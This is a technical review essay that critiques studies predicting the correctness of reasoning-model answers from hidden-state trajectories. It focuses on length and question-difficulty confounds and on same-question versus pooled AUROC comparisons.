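*Tracing the Traces* tested three reasoning models with about 14 billion weights each: R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-14B. The problems were 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, and 180 travelling-salesman puzzles, which ask for an efficient route through 6 to 13 points. Each model attempted every problem five times.

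Let $g_1, \ldots, g_N$ be the averages of a trace's 500-token blocks at one layer, $v_n = g_n - g_{n-1}$ the steps between them, and $u = g_N - g_1$ the line from start to end. The three measures are

$$\text{cumulative} = \sum_{n=2}^{N}\|v_n\|, \qquad \text{net} = \frac{\|u\|}{N}, \qquad \text{aligned} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\frac{v_n \cdot u}{\|v_n\|\,\|u\|},$$

each averaged over all layers. They need no training and no labelled examples. Incorrect traces had higher cumulative change, so the study reversed its sign before computing the AUROC.

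| Model | Problems | Net | Cumulative (reversed) | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GPQA | 0.688 | 0.690 | 0.670 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME | 0.757 | 0.697 | 0.755 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Travelling salesman | 0.641 | 0.687 | 0.662 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | GPQA | 0.744 | 0.740 | 0.744 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | AIME | 0.755 | 0.786 | 0.755 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | Travelling salesman | 0.625 | 0.785 | 0.733 |
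| Qwen3-14B | GPQA | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.635 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME | 0.921 | 0.947 | 0.909 |
| Qwen3-14B | Travelling salesman | 0.637 | 0.748 | 0.679 |

The paper gives mean scores of 0.71 for net change, 0.74 for cumulative change and 0.73 for aligned change. Two measures of movement across layers averaged 0.58 and 0.67, and three measures of the model's confidence in its answer averaged between 0.44 and 0.59. Phi-4's scores for net and aligned change are identical to three decimals on both GPQA and AIME, which is unlikely for two different formulas and may be a copying error.

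The paper interprets its results to mean that correct traces travel further from their starting point and wander less on the way. But all three measures depend on the number of blocks. Cumulative change adds one term per step, so if every step is the same size, it grows with the trace's length. The net-change measure divides by $N$, which overcorrects for a random walk and gives shorter traces higher scores.

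Aligned change looks safer because it is an average of cosines. However, the steps add up to $u$, so the dot products $v_n \cdot u$ add up to $\|u\|^2$. If every step has length $s$, then

$$\text{aligned} = \frac{\|u\|^2}{(N-1)\,s\,\|u\|} = \frac{\|u\|}{(N-1)\,s},$$

which is directness, so it falls as the trace gets longer. The table compares two random walks with steps of length 1.

| Trace length | Blocks | Cumulative | Net | Aligned |
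|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 10 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 20,000 tokens | 40 | 39 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

All three measures give the shorter trace a better score, although both paths are the same kind of walk. If correct traces are usually shorter, each measure will predict correctness even when the shape of the path carries no information.

The study's only test of length is a rule that picks the shortest of the five answers to each problem. This rule was on average 1.4 points less accurate than majority voting, and the paper concludes that length alone is an unreliable sign of correctness. But majority voting uses the content of all five answers, so it is a hard baseline for a rule that uses only length. The rule also compares attempts at the same problem, whereas the AUROCs pool traces from many problems. The paper gives no AUROC for token count, so readers can't directly compare length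 with the path measures.

The researchers also used the path measures to choose answers, accepting the first answer whose score passed a threshold and taking a majority vote if none did. On average, this was 2.6 points more accurate than majority voting and used 48% fewer tokens. Applying a threshold to token count in the same procedure would have tested length more fairly than the shortest-answer rule did.

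Another study, *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, gives a rough idea of how well length alone predicts correctness. On GPQA Diamond, it used the number of generated tokens as a predictor and treated shorter responses as more likely to be correct. The AUROC was 0.66 for Qwen3-4B and 0.68 for Qwen3-8B. On the same questions, the path measures for the larger Qwen3-14B had AUROCs between 0.635 and 0.671. The models and output limits differ, but these results don't suggest that the path measures improve on counting tokens.

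Results from partial traces are more encouraging. After 4,000 tokens, every unfinished trace has eight blocks, so the number of blocks can't separate correct traces from incorrect ones. *Tracing the Traces* still reported AUROCs above 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens. At that stage, net change did better than cumulative change on GPQA and AIME, but worse on the travelling-salesman puzzles. So the measures probably detect something besides length, though it could be problem difficulty.

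### Displacement and curvature

TRACED, the method from *Beyond Scalars*, describes each trace by its net displacement divided by its token count and by its average curvature. It computes both in the eight coordinates chosen using labelled traces, then fits one two-dimensional normal distribution to correct traces and another to incorrect ones. It classifies a new trace as correct if its two values are more probable under the distribution for correct traces.

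The researchers sampled ten traces per question from two reasoning models and two instruction-tuned models. The six benchmarks are GPQA and tests of grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, theorem-based science problems, social situations and the morals of fables. The table averages the published AUROCs over all six benchmarks. The linear probe reads the hidden state of the last token.

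| Model | TRACED | Displacement only | Curvature only | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Individual scores range from 0.62 to 0.87. Correct traces had higher displacement per token and lower curvature, and combining the two measures beat either one alone in all 24 pairings of model and benchmark. But TRACED's advantage over the linear probe is small. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on competition mathematics, TRACED scored 0.749 and the probe 0.747, a difference the paper reports as statistically significant.

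Some of the comparisons may rest on very few traces. For Qwen3-4B on GPQA, the scores of all seven competing methods are multiples of 0.02. That would happen if there were only 50 pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace, for example from 5 correct and 10 incorrect traces. TRACED's score of 0.705 isn't a multiple of 0.02, so it may come from a different set of traces.

The paper compares TRACED with seven other methods, but token count isn't one of them. The appendix lists measures of output probability, classifiers trained on hidden states, and two earlier geometric methods. The paper's evidence that TRACED works regardless of reasoning complexity and length doesn't control for trace length. The evidence is that AUROC varied by less than 0.03 between easy, medium and hard questions, but the paper sorted the questions by the number of steps in the reference solution, and a question with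 a four-step solution can produce a trace of 500 tokens or 15,000.

The researchers took 16 traces per question from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, grouped them by length, and plotted average net displacement against token count on logarithmic axes. The slope was 0.82 for correct traces and 0.53 for incorrect ones. A straight path would give a slope of 1 and a random walk 0.5, so the paper describes correct reasoning as directed and incorrect reasoning as close to a random walk.

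With these slopes, a trace ten times as long has 6.6 times the net displacement if it is correct and 3.4 times if it is incorrect. Displacement per token, TRACED's main measure, is therefore 34% lower in the longer correct trace and 66% lower in the longer incorrect one. Because the measure falls with length in both groups, part of its success may come from incorrect traces being longer.

The slopes compare different traces of different lengths and don't follow any one trace as it grows. Long correct traces probably come from harder questions than short correct ones, so the slopes may partly reflect the mix of questions. According to the appendix, each point averages traces within 10,000 tokens of the target length. With a 16,384-token limit, every point between about 6,400 and 10,000 tokens would then average all the traces, and the curve would be flat there. The stated window is probably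 a misprint for a much narrower one.

Average curvature doesn't automatically grow with trace length, so length is less likely to explain its results. But longer steps both lower TRACED's curvature and raise displacement per token. Correct traces could therefore show the pattern that the paper attributes to progress and stability simply because they take longer steps.

### Speed at the most active layer

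*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* measures speed directly. Its measure, StALT, averages the distance between the states of neighbouring tokens, giving more weight to layers that change the token's state a lot:

$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_{t,\ell}\,\|h_t^{\ell} - h_{t-1}^{\ell}\|, \qquad w_{t,\ell} = \frac{e^{c_{t,\ell}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{c_{t,k}/\tau}}.$$

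Here $h_t^{\ell}$ is the state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $c_{t,\ell} = \|h_t^{\ell} - h_t^{\ell-1}\|$ is the size of that layer's update. The constant $\tau$, normally 1, sets how much extra weight the largest updates get.

With $\tau = 1$, a layer whose update has size 30 gets about 148 times the weight of one whose update has size 25. For the three Qwen3 models tested, using only the layer with the largest update gave the same AUROC to four decimals on MATH-500 and GPQA. In these models, StALT is in effect the average speed at whichever layer changes each token's state most.

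StALT is an average, so adding more steps of the same size doesn't change it, and it has no built-in dependence on trace length. The study also compared StALT with token count, which the other two studies did not do. It used mathematics problems, GPQA and MMLU-Pro to test five reasoning models and two models without reasoning training. It split MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, into STEM and other subjects. Each cell gives the AUROC of token count, then that of StALT.

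| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA | MMLU-Pro, STEM | MMLU-Pro, other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.59, 0.60 | 0.78, 0.80 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.73, 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.71, 0.69 | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.72, 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70, 0.74 | 0.83, 0.81 | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.73, 0.77 | 0.68, 0.70 | 0.72, 0.75 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.74, 0.72 | 0.77, 0.68 | 0.58, 0.56 | 0.72, 0.65 | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.69, 0.64 |
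| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.63, 0.60 | 0.69, 0.64 | 0.77, 0.60 | 0.73, 0.53 | 0.72, 0.56 | 0.71, 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.65, 0.54 | 0.53, 0.59 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.52 | 0.51, 0.41 | 0.56, 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79, 0.56 | 0.67, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.72, 0.56 | 0.69, 0.48 | 0.68, 0.54 |

StALT has a small advantage over token count in the Qwen3 family, where the researchers first noticed the pattern. In SmolLM3 and GPT-OSS, the other two reasoning models, token count predicts correctness better on every set of questions, by 0.17 on GPQA for GPT-OSS. Token count is also the better predictor across the seven models as a whole. Some of its success comes easily, because responses that reach the length limit without giving an answer are both as long as possible and marked wrong.

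To check whether StALT merely reflects response length, the researchers divided Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 responses into groups of similar length and calculated the AUROC within each group. StALT remained predictive. This is the only direct test of length in the three studies, and it suggests that speed provides some information that token count doesn't. But it covers one model on one set of questions, and the paper describes the length groups as coarse. Responses of similar length can also come from questions of very different difficulty.

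On MATH-500, StALT scored 0.78, 0.70 and 0.75 for the three Qwen3 models when calculated only from their reasoning traces, about the same as for whole responses. When calculated only from the text after the trace, it scored 0.63, 0.55 and 0.57. So the result doesn't come mainly from the way a model writes up its final answer.

On GSM8K, neighbouring states in correct traces differ more in both direction and distance than those in failed traces. Cosine similarity between neighbouring states gave AUROCs of 0.19, 0.17 and 0.16 for the three Qwen3 models. With the sign reversed, these become 0.81, 0.83 and 0.84, about as good as StALT. The paper concludes that the signal is in the size of the movement and not in its direction, because replacing distance with cosine similarity gave much lower AUROCs. That doesn't follow, because an AUROC far below 0.5 is as informative as one equally far above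 it.

### Do correct traces move more or less?

Three papers measure movement differently, so their seemingly conflicting results may be compatible. *Tracing the Traces* found that correct traces had shorter total path lengths, while *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* found that they moved a greater average distance per token. *Beyond Scalars* treats large net displacement per token as a sign of progress.

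Two invented paths on a grid show how these measures can differ. Path A takes four steps of length 3, going east, north, east and north, and ends at (6,6). Path B takes 16 steps of length 2, six east, two west, six north and two south, and ends at (8,8).

| Measure | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Total movement | 12 | 32 |
| Movement per step | 3 | 2 |
| Net displacement | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| Net displacement per step | 2.1 | 0.7 |

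If A is the correct trace and B the failed one, all three findings hold. The correct trace moves less in total, moves more per step, and ends further from its start per step taken. B has more total movement and a larger net displacement before dividing by the number of steps, mainly because it is longer. A trace can also be high on one per-step measure and low on the other. If A went back and forth between (0,0) and (3,0), it would still move 3 per step, but its net displacement would be zero.

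The studies also measure movement over different distances in the text. StALT compares neighbouring tokens, so it includes every jump from a word to a comma. *Tracing the Traces* averages hidden states over blocks of 500 tokens before measuring movement, which removes most of those jumps. Correct traces could therefore move faster than failed ones between tokens but more slowly between blocks.

In the travelling-salesman puzzles, cumulative change after 4,000 tokens predicted correctness well above chance among traces with the same number of blocks. Cumulative change differs between such traces only because their average speed between blocks differs. If the relationship had the same sign as for whole traces, the correct traces moved more slowly. A claim that correct reasoning "moves more" is therefore unclear without the unit of time and whether the figure is a total, an average or a straight-line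 distance.

### Easy questions or good reasoning?

All three studies pool traces from many questions before calculating an AUROC, so the correct and incorrect traces being compared nearly always answer different questions.

Suppose a model attempts 100 questions five times each. On 50 easy questions it gets four attempts right out of five, and on 50 hard ones it gets one right out of five. This gives 250 correct and 250 incorrect traces. Now give every trace from an easy question a score of 1 and every trace from a hard question a score of 0, without looking at the traces at all. Since 80% of the correct traces come from easy questions and 80% of the incorrect ones from hard questions, and ties count as half,

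$$\text{AUROC} = 0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.80.$$

That is higher than the average for any of the three measures in *Tracing the Traces*, even though this score can't distinguish a correct attempt at a question from an incorrect one.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two kinds of comparison:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{different}}.$$

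Here $\lambda$ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both traces answer the same question. In the invented example, each question has four such pairs, so they make up 400 of the 62,500 pairs, and $\lambda$ is 0.0064. Any score that depends only on the question has a same-question AUROC of exactly 0.5, because all attempts at the same question get tied scores.

$\lambda$ is also small in practice. In *Tracing the Traces*, each model produced 150 traces, five for each of 30 AIME problems. Five attempts can give at most six correct–incorrect pairs per problem, or 180 across all problems. If 100 traces are correct and 50 are incorrect, there are 5,000 pairs, so at least 96% compare different problems. The evaluation of StALT averages results over five separate runs. If each run contains one response per question, $\lambda$ is zero. TRACED is tested only on questions it hasn't seen,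 but a pooled AUROC can still reward it for detecting easy questions.

*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) measured the effective dimension of hidden-state paths, roughly the number of directions needed to capture most of a path's variation. It averaged this over three traces for each of 43 easy and 43 hard mathematics questions. The average separated hard questions from easy ones with AUROCs of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.96 in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights, respectively. After only a fifth of the trace, the scores were already 0.91, 0.93 and 0.95. A path measure this sensitive to difficulty would predict correctness in data pooled across questions even if all attempts at the same question looked alike.

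Bulut measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a response is correct, using 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 responses to 91,573 problems. The predictor for each response was the share of other attempts at the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt, so the share was either 0 or 1, but the AUROC was still 0.873. On GPQA Diamond, with 256 attempts per question from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same predictor reached 0.917.

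Bulut then rebuilt a published type of probe that uses the hidden states of a response's first four tokens to predict whether the answer will be correct. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 128 mathematics problems, its pooled AUROC was 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough correct and incorrect attempts to compare, its same-question AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing. The probe had learned to recognise problems that the model usually solves.

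These probes use individual early states, so the result may not apply to measures of a whole path. Another of Bulut's tests is closer to a whole-path measure. It combined 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens, including some of hidden-state geometry, with facts known before the model started writing, such as the problem's topic and official difficulty level. Adding the summaries raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.054 to +0.167. The test set had only 17 problems, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

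The drop also appears in other models. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 traces per question from four models. They trained linear predictors on hidden states from about 15% of the way through each trace and tested them on new questions in both ways.

| Questions | AUROC, across questions | AUROC, same question |
|---|---|---|
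| Grade-school mathematics | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The same-question figure is the AUROC computed within each question, then averaged over all questions with at least one correct and one incorrect trace. The AUROC hardly changed for one combination of model and task, R1-Distill-Llama-8B on grade-school mathematics, where it went from 0.63 to 0.62.

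Hidden states contain some information about whether an individual attempt is correct. He and colleagues trained on pairs of correct and incorrect traces from the same question, using states from the last part of the reasoning. On new questions, the same-question AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.94. These late states may already contain the answer, so the high scores don't necessarily reflect the quality of the path leading to it.

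Measures of confidence have the same weakness. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that 99.05% of correct–incorrect pairs came from different questions. One score, based on the gap between the model's top token choices, had an AUROC of 0.801 on those pairs, 0.583 on pairs from the same question, and 0.799 on all pairs pooled. Ranking every same-question pair correctly would have raised the pooled AUROC only to about 0.803. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports pooled AUROCs of 0.732 to 0.752 for multi-turn AI agents, but same-task AUROCs of 0.498 to 0.542.

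A score pooled across questions can still help someone decide which of a model's answers to check by hand, because it can indicate which questions are hard. But only comparing traces from the same question can support the claim that good and bad reasoning follow differently shaped paths.

In one experiment in *Tracing the Traces*, a classifier used net and cumulative change to choose among five unfinished attempts at the same problem. It picked one after 2,000 tokens, when all five had the same number of blocks, and stopped the other four. The chosen traces were 2.1 points more accurate on average than a majority vote over five complete attempts. This is promising, because a majority vote usually beats a random choice of one attempt. The evidence from AIME is thin, though, because the gains of 3.3 to 6.7 points there amount to only one or two problems.

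Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty, but the attempts can still differ in length and in when they state the final answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Hidden states still predicted which of two responses to the same question was correct. But in 78% of the 237 pairs in one set, the correct response stated its final answer later than the incorrect one, and the predictive signal followed this timing.

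A convincing test would therefore compare the same-question AUROC of a path measure with that of token count, then repeat the comparison using only pairs of traces with similar lengths. Questions that a model always or never solves contribute no pairs of correct and failed traces, so the test needs many attempts at questions of medium difficulty. None of the three studies reports this test, although each collected several responses per question.

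## Locating the correctness signal and testing whether it transfers

A score that predicts correct answers may get its information from the shape of the path, the path's last point, or the question. Researchers can find out which by giving a predictor only part of the path, or only its last point, and measuring how much worse it does. They can then try the same predictor on another subject or on answers in another format.

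### Early and late steps

Sun and colleagues compared correct and incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They measured the distances between final-layer hidden states at step boundaries.

| Movement | Correct | Incorrect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to Step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 | −0.3 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 | −4.3 |
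| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 | −13.4 |

Only the two late differences are statistically significant. Incorrect solutions cover about 12% less distance in the final move than correct ones. The pattern appears among solutions with exactly four steps and is similar at other step counts, so the extra steps in incorrect solutions don't explain it.

Sun and colleagues then trained logistic regressions, a type of linear probe, to predict correctness, and tested them on new questions. The middle column shows the AUROC averaged over all layers in one training run, and the last column shows the best result averaged over three runs.

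| Input to the predictor | Average over layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| States before Steps 1 and 2 | 0.61 | – |
| Change from Step 1 to Step 2 | 0.63 | – |
| Final state only | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Final state and last change | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Number of steps | – | 0.65 |
| Output-based features | – | 0.77 |

The output-based features come from decoding the states at step boundaries into next-token probabilities. They include the probability of the top token and the rank of the answer marker.

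Late states are far more informative than early ones, but by the time a model is about to write the answer marker, it has usually finished the last calculation. The predictor may therefore detect uncertainty about a number the model has already written. Sun and colleagues' term for this, "mid-reasoning prediction", makes the prediction sound earlier than it is.

Adding movement to the final state barely improves the prediction of correctness. It raises the average from 0.81 to 0.83 in one run, but over three runs the final state alone scores slightly higher (0.859, against 0.853 with movement), a difference well within the noise. Sun and colleagues nevertheless conclude that correctness is reflected in the path to the final state as well as in the final state itself.

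A linear predictor can't really test that claim. If $h_{\text{end}}$ is the final state and $h_{\text{prev}}$ the one before it, then

$$w_1 \cdot h_{\text{end}} + w_2 \cdot (h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{prev}}) = (w_1 + w_2)\cdot h_{\text{end}} - w_2 \cdot h_{\text{prev}}.$$

Giving the predictor the last change is the same as giving it a second position. Directness and curvature are not linear in the states, and Sun and colleagues didn't test either measure.

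Solution length is unlikely to explain the correctness signal. Accuracy falls from 96% for two-step solutions to 68% for seven-step ones, but step count alone gives an AUROC of only 0.65. When Sun and colleagues resampled the data to balance length, the late-step predictor still reached 0.85. Token count would be a finer baseline than step count, and it gave an AUROC of 0.67 with the same model and benchmark in the study that introduced StALT.

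Question difficulty is harder to exclude. The model always chose its most probable token, so each question has only one solution, and correct and incorrect solutions always come from different questions. The weak early results are somewhat reassuring, because the state before Step 1 comes straight after the question, and a predictor that could detect difficulty from the question should have done better than 0.61. But a model may represent difficulty more clearly after working on the question, in which case the late states would also contain that information.

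### The same predictor on new material

Sun and colleagues tested the GSM8K predictor on other material without retraining it. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on the competition problems of MATH-500, to 0.64 on the exam questions of MMLU, and to 0.60 on GSM8K answers that the model wrote without a required format.

The last figure is the most damaging because the predictor lost most of its ability to rank solutions when only the layout changed, with the same model and benchmark. The published breakdown of free-form answers covers 7,474 responses, almost exactly the number of training questions, so the predictor may even have trained on these questions. What it learned depends heavily on the "Step" headings and the answer marker. The same change affected the probes for step number much less.

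A new benchmark may contain a correctness signal even if a predictor fails to transfer to it. If correct and incorrect solutions separate along different directions in two benchmarks, a predictor trained on one could perform at chance on the other, although a retrained one would do well. Sun and colleagues plausibly attribute the drop to different kinds of error in different tasks, but they don't report retrained predictors or step-count scores on the new benchmarks. Harder problems in MATH-500 probably need longer solutions, so length could account for part of the 0.73.

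### Can the first fifth of a trace predict the answer?

*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* reports a much stronger early signal. Using the hidden-state path over the first 20% of tokens, a predictor distinguished correct from incorrect attempts with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.88. The path came from one layer and was reduced to 15 principal components. The data were three attempts at each of 43 easy and 43 hard MATH-500 questions, which the study also used to measure difficulty.

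Most questions had the same outcome on all three attempts, so the predictor could do well by recognising the question. The published accuracies show how well that would work. The 7B model got 124 of 129 attempts right on easy questions and 62 of 129 on hard ones, which makes 186 correct and 72 incorrect traces. A score of 1 for every easy question and 0 for every hard one gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{124 \times 67 + \tfrac{1}{2}(124 \times 5 + 62 \times 67)}{186 \times 72} = 0.80.$$

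The table gives the same calculation for each model next to the results for the path.

| Model | Easy/hard label only | First 64 tokens | First 20% | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1.5B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 7B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

For the 1.5B model, the difficulty label predicts correctness better than the early path does. For the other two models, the path predicts better by 0.08 to 0.10 at the 20% mark. That margin may reflect something about the attempt, but it may also reflect finer differences in difficulty that the two-valued label misses. In the 0.5B model, the whole trace predicts no better than its first 64 tokens, as one would expect if the predictor mostly identifies the question.

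The choice of features makes this easy. The predictor's 77 inputs include the first state of the trace, which depends only on the question and the first token, so attempts at the same question that begin with the same token share it exactly. Another 15 inputs give the mean velocity, which is just the last state minus the first, divided by the number of steps. Only two of the 77 describe speed, and the study doesn't report how well the predictor does with those two alone.

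The baseline comparisons are inconclusive. At 20% of the trace, the path predictor scored 0.90 for the 7B model, and a hidden-state score from LLM-Check, an earlier error-detection method, scored 0.89. On complete traces, the gap widened, with scores of 0.91 and 0.83. Chain-of-Embedding, the layer-path method from 2024, scored 0.76. But the path predictor learned from labelled answers, while the other methods use fixed scores, so some of its advantage probably comes from training. The study has no question-only or length baseline.

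This mostly resolves the conflict with Sun and colleagues. GSM8K contains only grade-school problems, so the question itself is a weaker predictor of whether the model will succeed. In a set made up of the easiest and hardest competition problems, difficulty strongly predicts success from the first token. Differences in models and features may also contribute to the conflict, and running both predictors on both sets of questions would test this directly.

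Bulut's results also support this. The early probe's score across questions fell from 0.849 after four tokens to 0.678 after eight, 0.586 after 16 and about 0.55 from 32 onwards. The probe received only the most recent tokens as input, so information about the question faded as the model wrote more. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* includes the first state in its inputs, which may be why its signal lasts.

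Bulut also looked for an early signal that differs between attempts at the same question. Training a probe after subtracting each problem's average state gave a same-question AUROC of 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 after 32. Bulut then trained a separate probe for each of 22 problems, and three of these showed a strong signal after four tokens. In two of the three problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. In the third, the lengths matched, so the attempts seem to have differed in content from the start.

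*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found a larger effect in responses that had not yet stated an answer. Across 73 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same question, a probe ranked the correct response higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for output probabilities and question features. The 95% interval is wide, from 64% to 83%, because there were so few pairs. The timing of the stated answers could also still explain the result.

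### Effective dimension without a length correction

The main result of *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* is that effective dimension separates hard questions from easy ones. For the 7B model, capturing 95% of a path's variation took an average of 155 principal components on easy questions and 285 on hard ones.

A longer trace can have a higher effective dimension because the number of points caps the value, as it does for Anderson's count of components. For random, unrelated points in 3,584 dimensions, the effective dimension is about 180 with 200 tokens and about 360 with 400, even though the kind of movement is the same.

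To check whether the output limit of 1,200 tokens had created the result, the study excluded every trace that hit the limit. The gap between hard and easy questions fell only from 129 to 119 for the 7B model. However, the remaining traces can still differ greatly in length. Measuring only the first 20% of each trace doesn't control for length either, because 20% of a long trace is longer than 20% of a short one.

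A second measure, the participation ratio, depends less on the many small directions that extra tokens add. It was also higher for hard questions, but only by 2.5 to 5.4, and the study didn't correct it for length.

So nobody has shown that the result holds after controlling for length, and the closest evidence suggests that much of it would disappear. When Gjølbye and colleagues corrected a similar count of components for length, it lost most of its correlation with difficulty on programming problems. Researchers could easily test this directly by computing effective dimension on only the first 200 tokens of each trace and comparing hard with easy questions again. At least 242 of the 258 traces from each model are long enough.

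### Comparing the start with the end

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, used only the hidden states at the two ends of the path. At every layer, they subtracted the state at the marker that opens a reasoning model's trace from the state at the marker that closes it. They averaged this change over 10,000 correct traces and, separately, over 10,000 incorrect ones. The method labels a new trace as correct if its change is closer to the correct average than to the incorrect one.

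For example, suppose the average change is (4,1) for correct traces and (1,2) for incorrect ones. A new trace that changes by (3,1) is 1 away from the first and 2.2 away from the second, so the method labels it correct.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on 64 attempts at each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025, using averages from older competition problems. The third column shows the accuracy of giving every attempt the more common label. The last column averages the success rates on correct and incorrect attempts, which equals the AUROC for a yes-or-no label.

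| Model and year | Accuracy | Always guessing the common label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2024 | 80.9% | 55.0% | 0.80 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2025 | 85.2% | 65.0% | 0.85 |
| Polaris-4B, 2024 | 81.1% | 79.2% | 0.70 |
| Polaris-4B, 2025 | 77.7% | 75.4% | 0.75 |

An accuracy of 81% is impressive for Nemotron, but for Polaris it is barely better than guessing that every answer is correct, because Polaris solves most of these problems. The scores also pool different problems, so differences in problem difficulty may account for part of the accuracy.

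Liang and colleagues also ran a better test. For each question, they picked the attempt whose change was closest to the average for correct traces. Each cell compares the accuracy of a random attempt with the accuracy of the chosen one.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | 45.0% → 66.7% | 35.0% → 40.0% | 41.9% → 46.5% |
| Polaris-4B | 79.2% → 83.3% | 75.4% → 76.7% | 55.2% → 52.5% |
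| DeepSeek 8B | 87.1% → 90.0% | 75.8% → 83.3% | 54.9% → 56.6% |

Differences in question difficulty can't explain these gains, because the choice is between attempts at the same question. The chosen attempt was better in eight of nine cases, which is some of the best evidence that hidden states distinguish good attempts from bad ones. But apart from Nemotron's 21.7-point gain on AIME 2024, the average improvement is about 3 points, and a single AIME problem is worth 3.3. There is also no length baseline, so if correct attempts tend to be shorter, picking the shortest might work as well.

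The gains are not evidence about the path's shape. All attempts at a question have the same starting state, because the model has written nothing yet. If $V$ is the average change for correct traces, the method ranks attempts at each layer by

$$\|(h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}) - V\| = \|h_{\text{end}} - (h_{\text{start}} + V)\|,$$

and $h_{\text{start}} + V$ is a fixed point for that question. The ranking therefore depends only on where each attempt ends.

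The last hidden states of a trace may simply encode the answer. *Silence the Judge* (2026) plotted these states for responses to GSM8K and found 913 correct ones at an average distance of 0.25 from the centre and 34 incorrect ones at about 1.03. Correct responses share an answer and wrong ones usually don't, so states that encode the answer would produce this pattern even if they held no information about the quality of the reasoning.

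Transfer was mixed. On GPQA's science questions, choosing by the mathematics averages raised Nemotron's score by 4.6 points and DeepSeek's by 1.7, but lowered Polaris's by 2.7. Liang and colleagues also tested questions from law, finance and other fields, using new averages from the same dataset as those questions, with accuracies of 60.4% for Nemotron and 59.2% for Polaris. They report two counts for Nemotron, 1,263 and 2,737. If these are its correct and incorrect test answers, labelling every answer incorrect would have been right 68.4% of the time.

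### Does the signal need hidden states at all?

Liang and colleagues also had one model read another's traces and ranked the attempts by the reader's hidden states. With Nemotron-1.5B as the reader, the accuracy of majority voting on a 7B DeepSeek model's attempts rose from 76.7% to 80.0%. The gain is one AIME problem, which is too little to support their claim that reinforcement learning produces better-separated states than imitation. But if the result holds up, a reader model can recover some of the correctness signal from the text alone.

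In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) measured how much hidden states improve predictions of correctness over the text alone. They trained a small network on the hidden states of 4B and 8B Qwen3 reasoning models solving hard mathematics problems, and tested it on separate problems. The network predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and the frequency of backtracking sentences, scored 0.78 and 0.77.

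The difference is statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum that would count. Combining the network's score with the text features did better than the text features alone, so the hidden states add some information, though much less than you would expect from the 0.81 alone.

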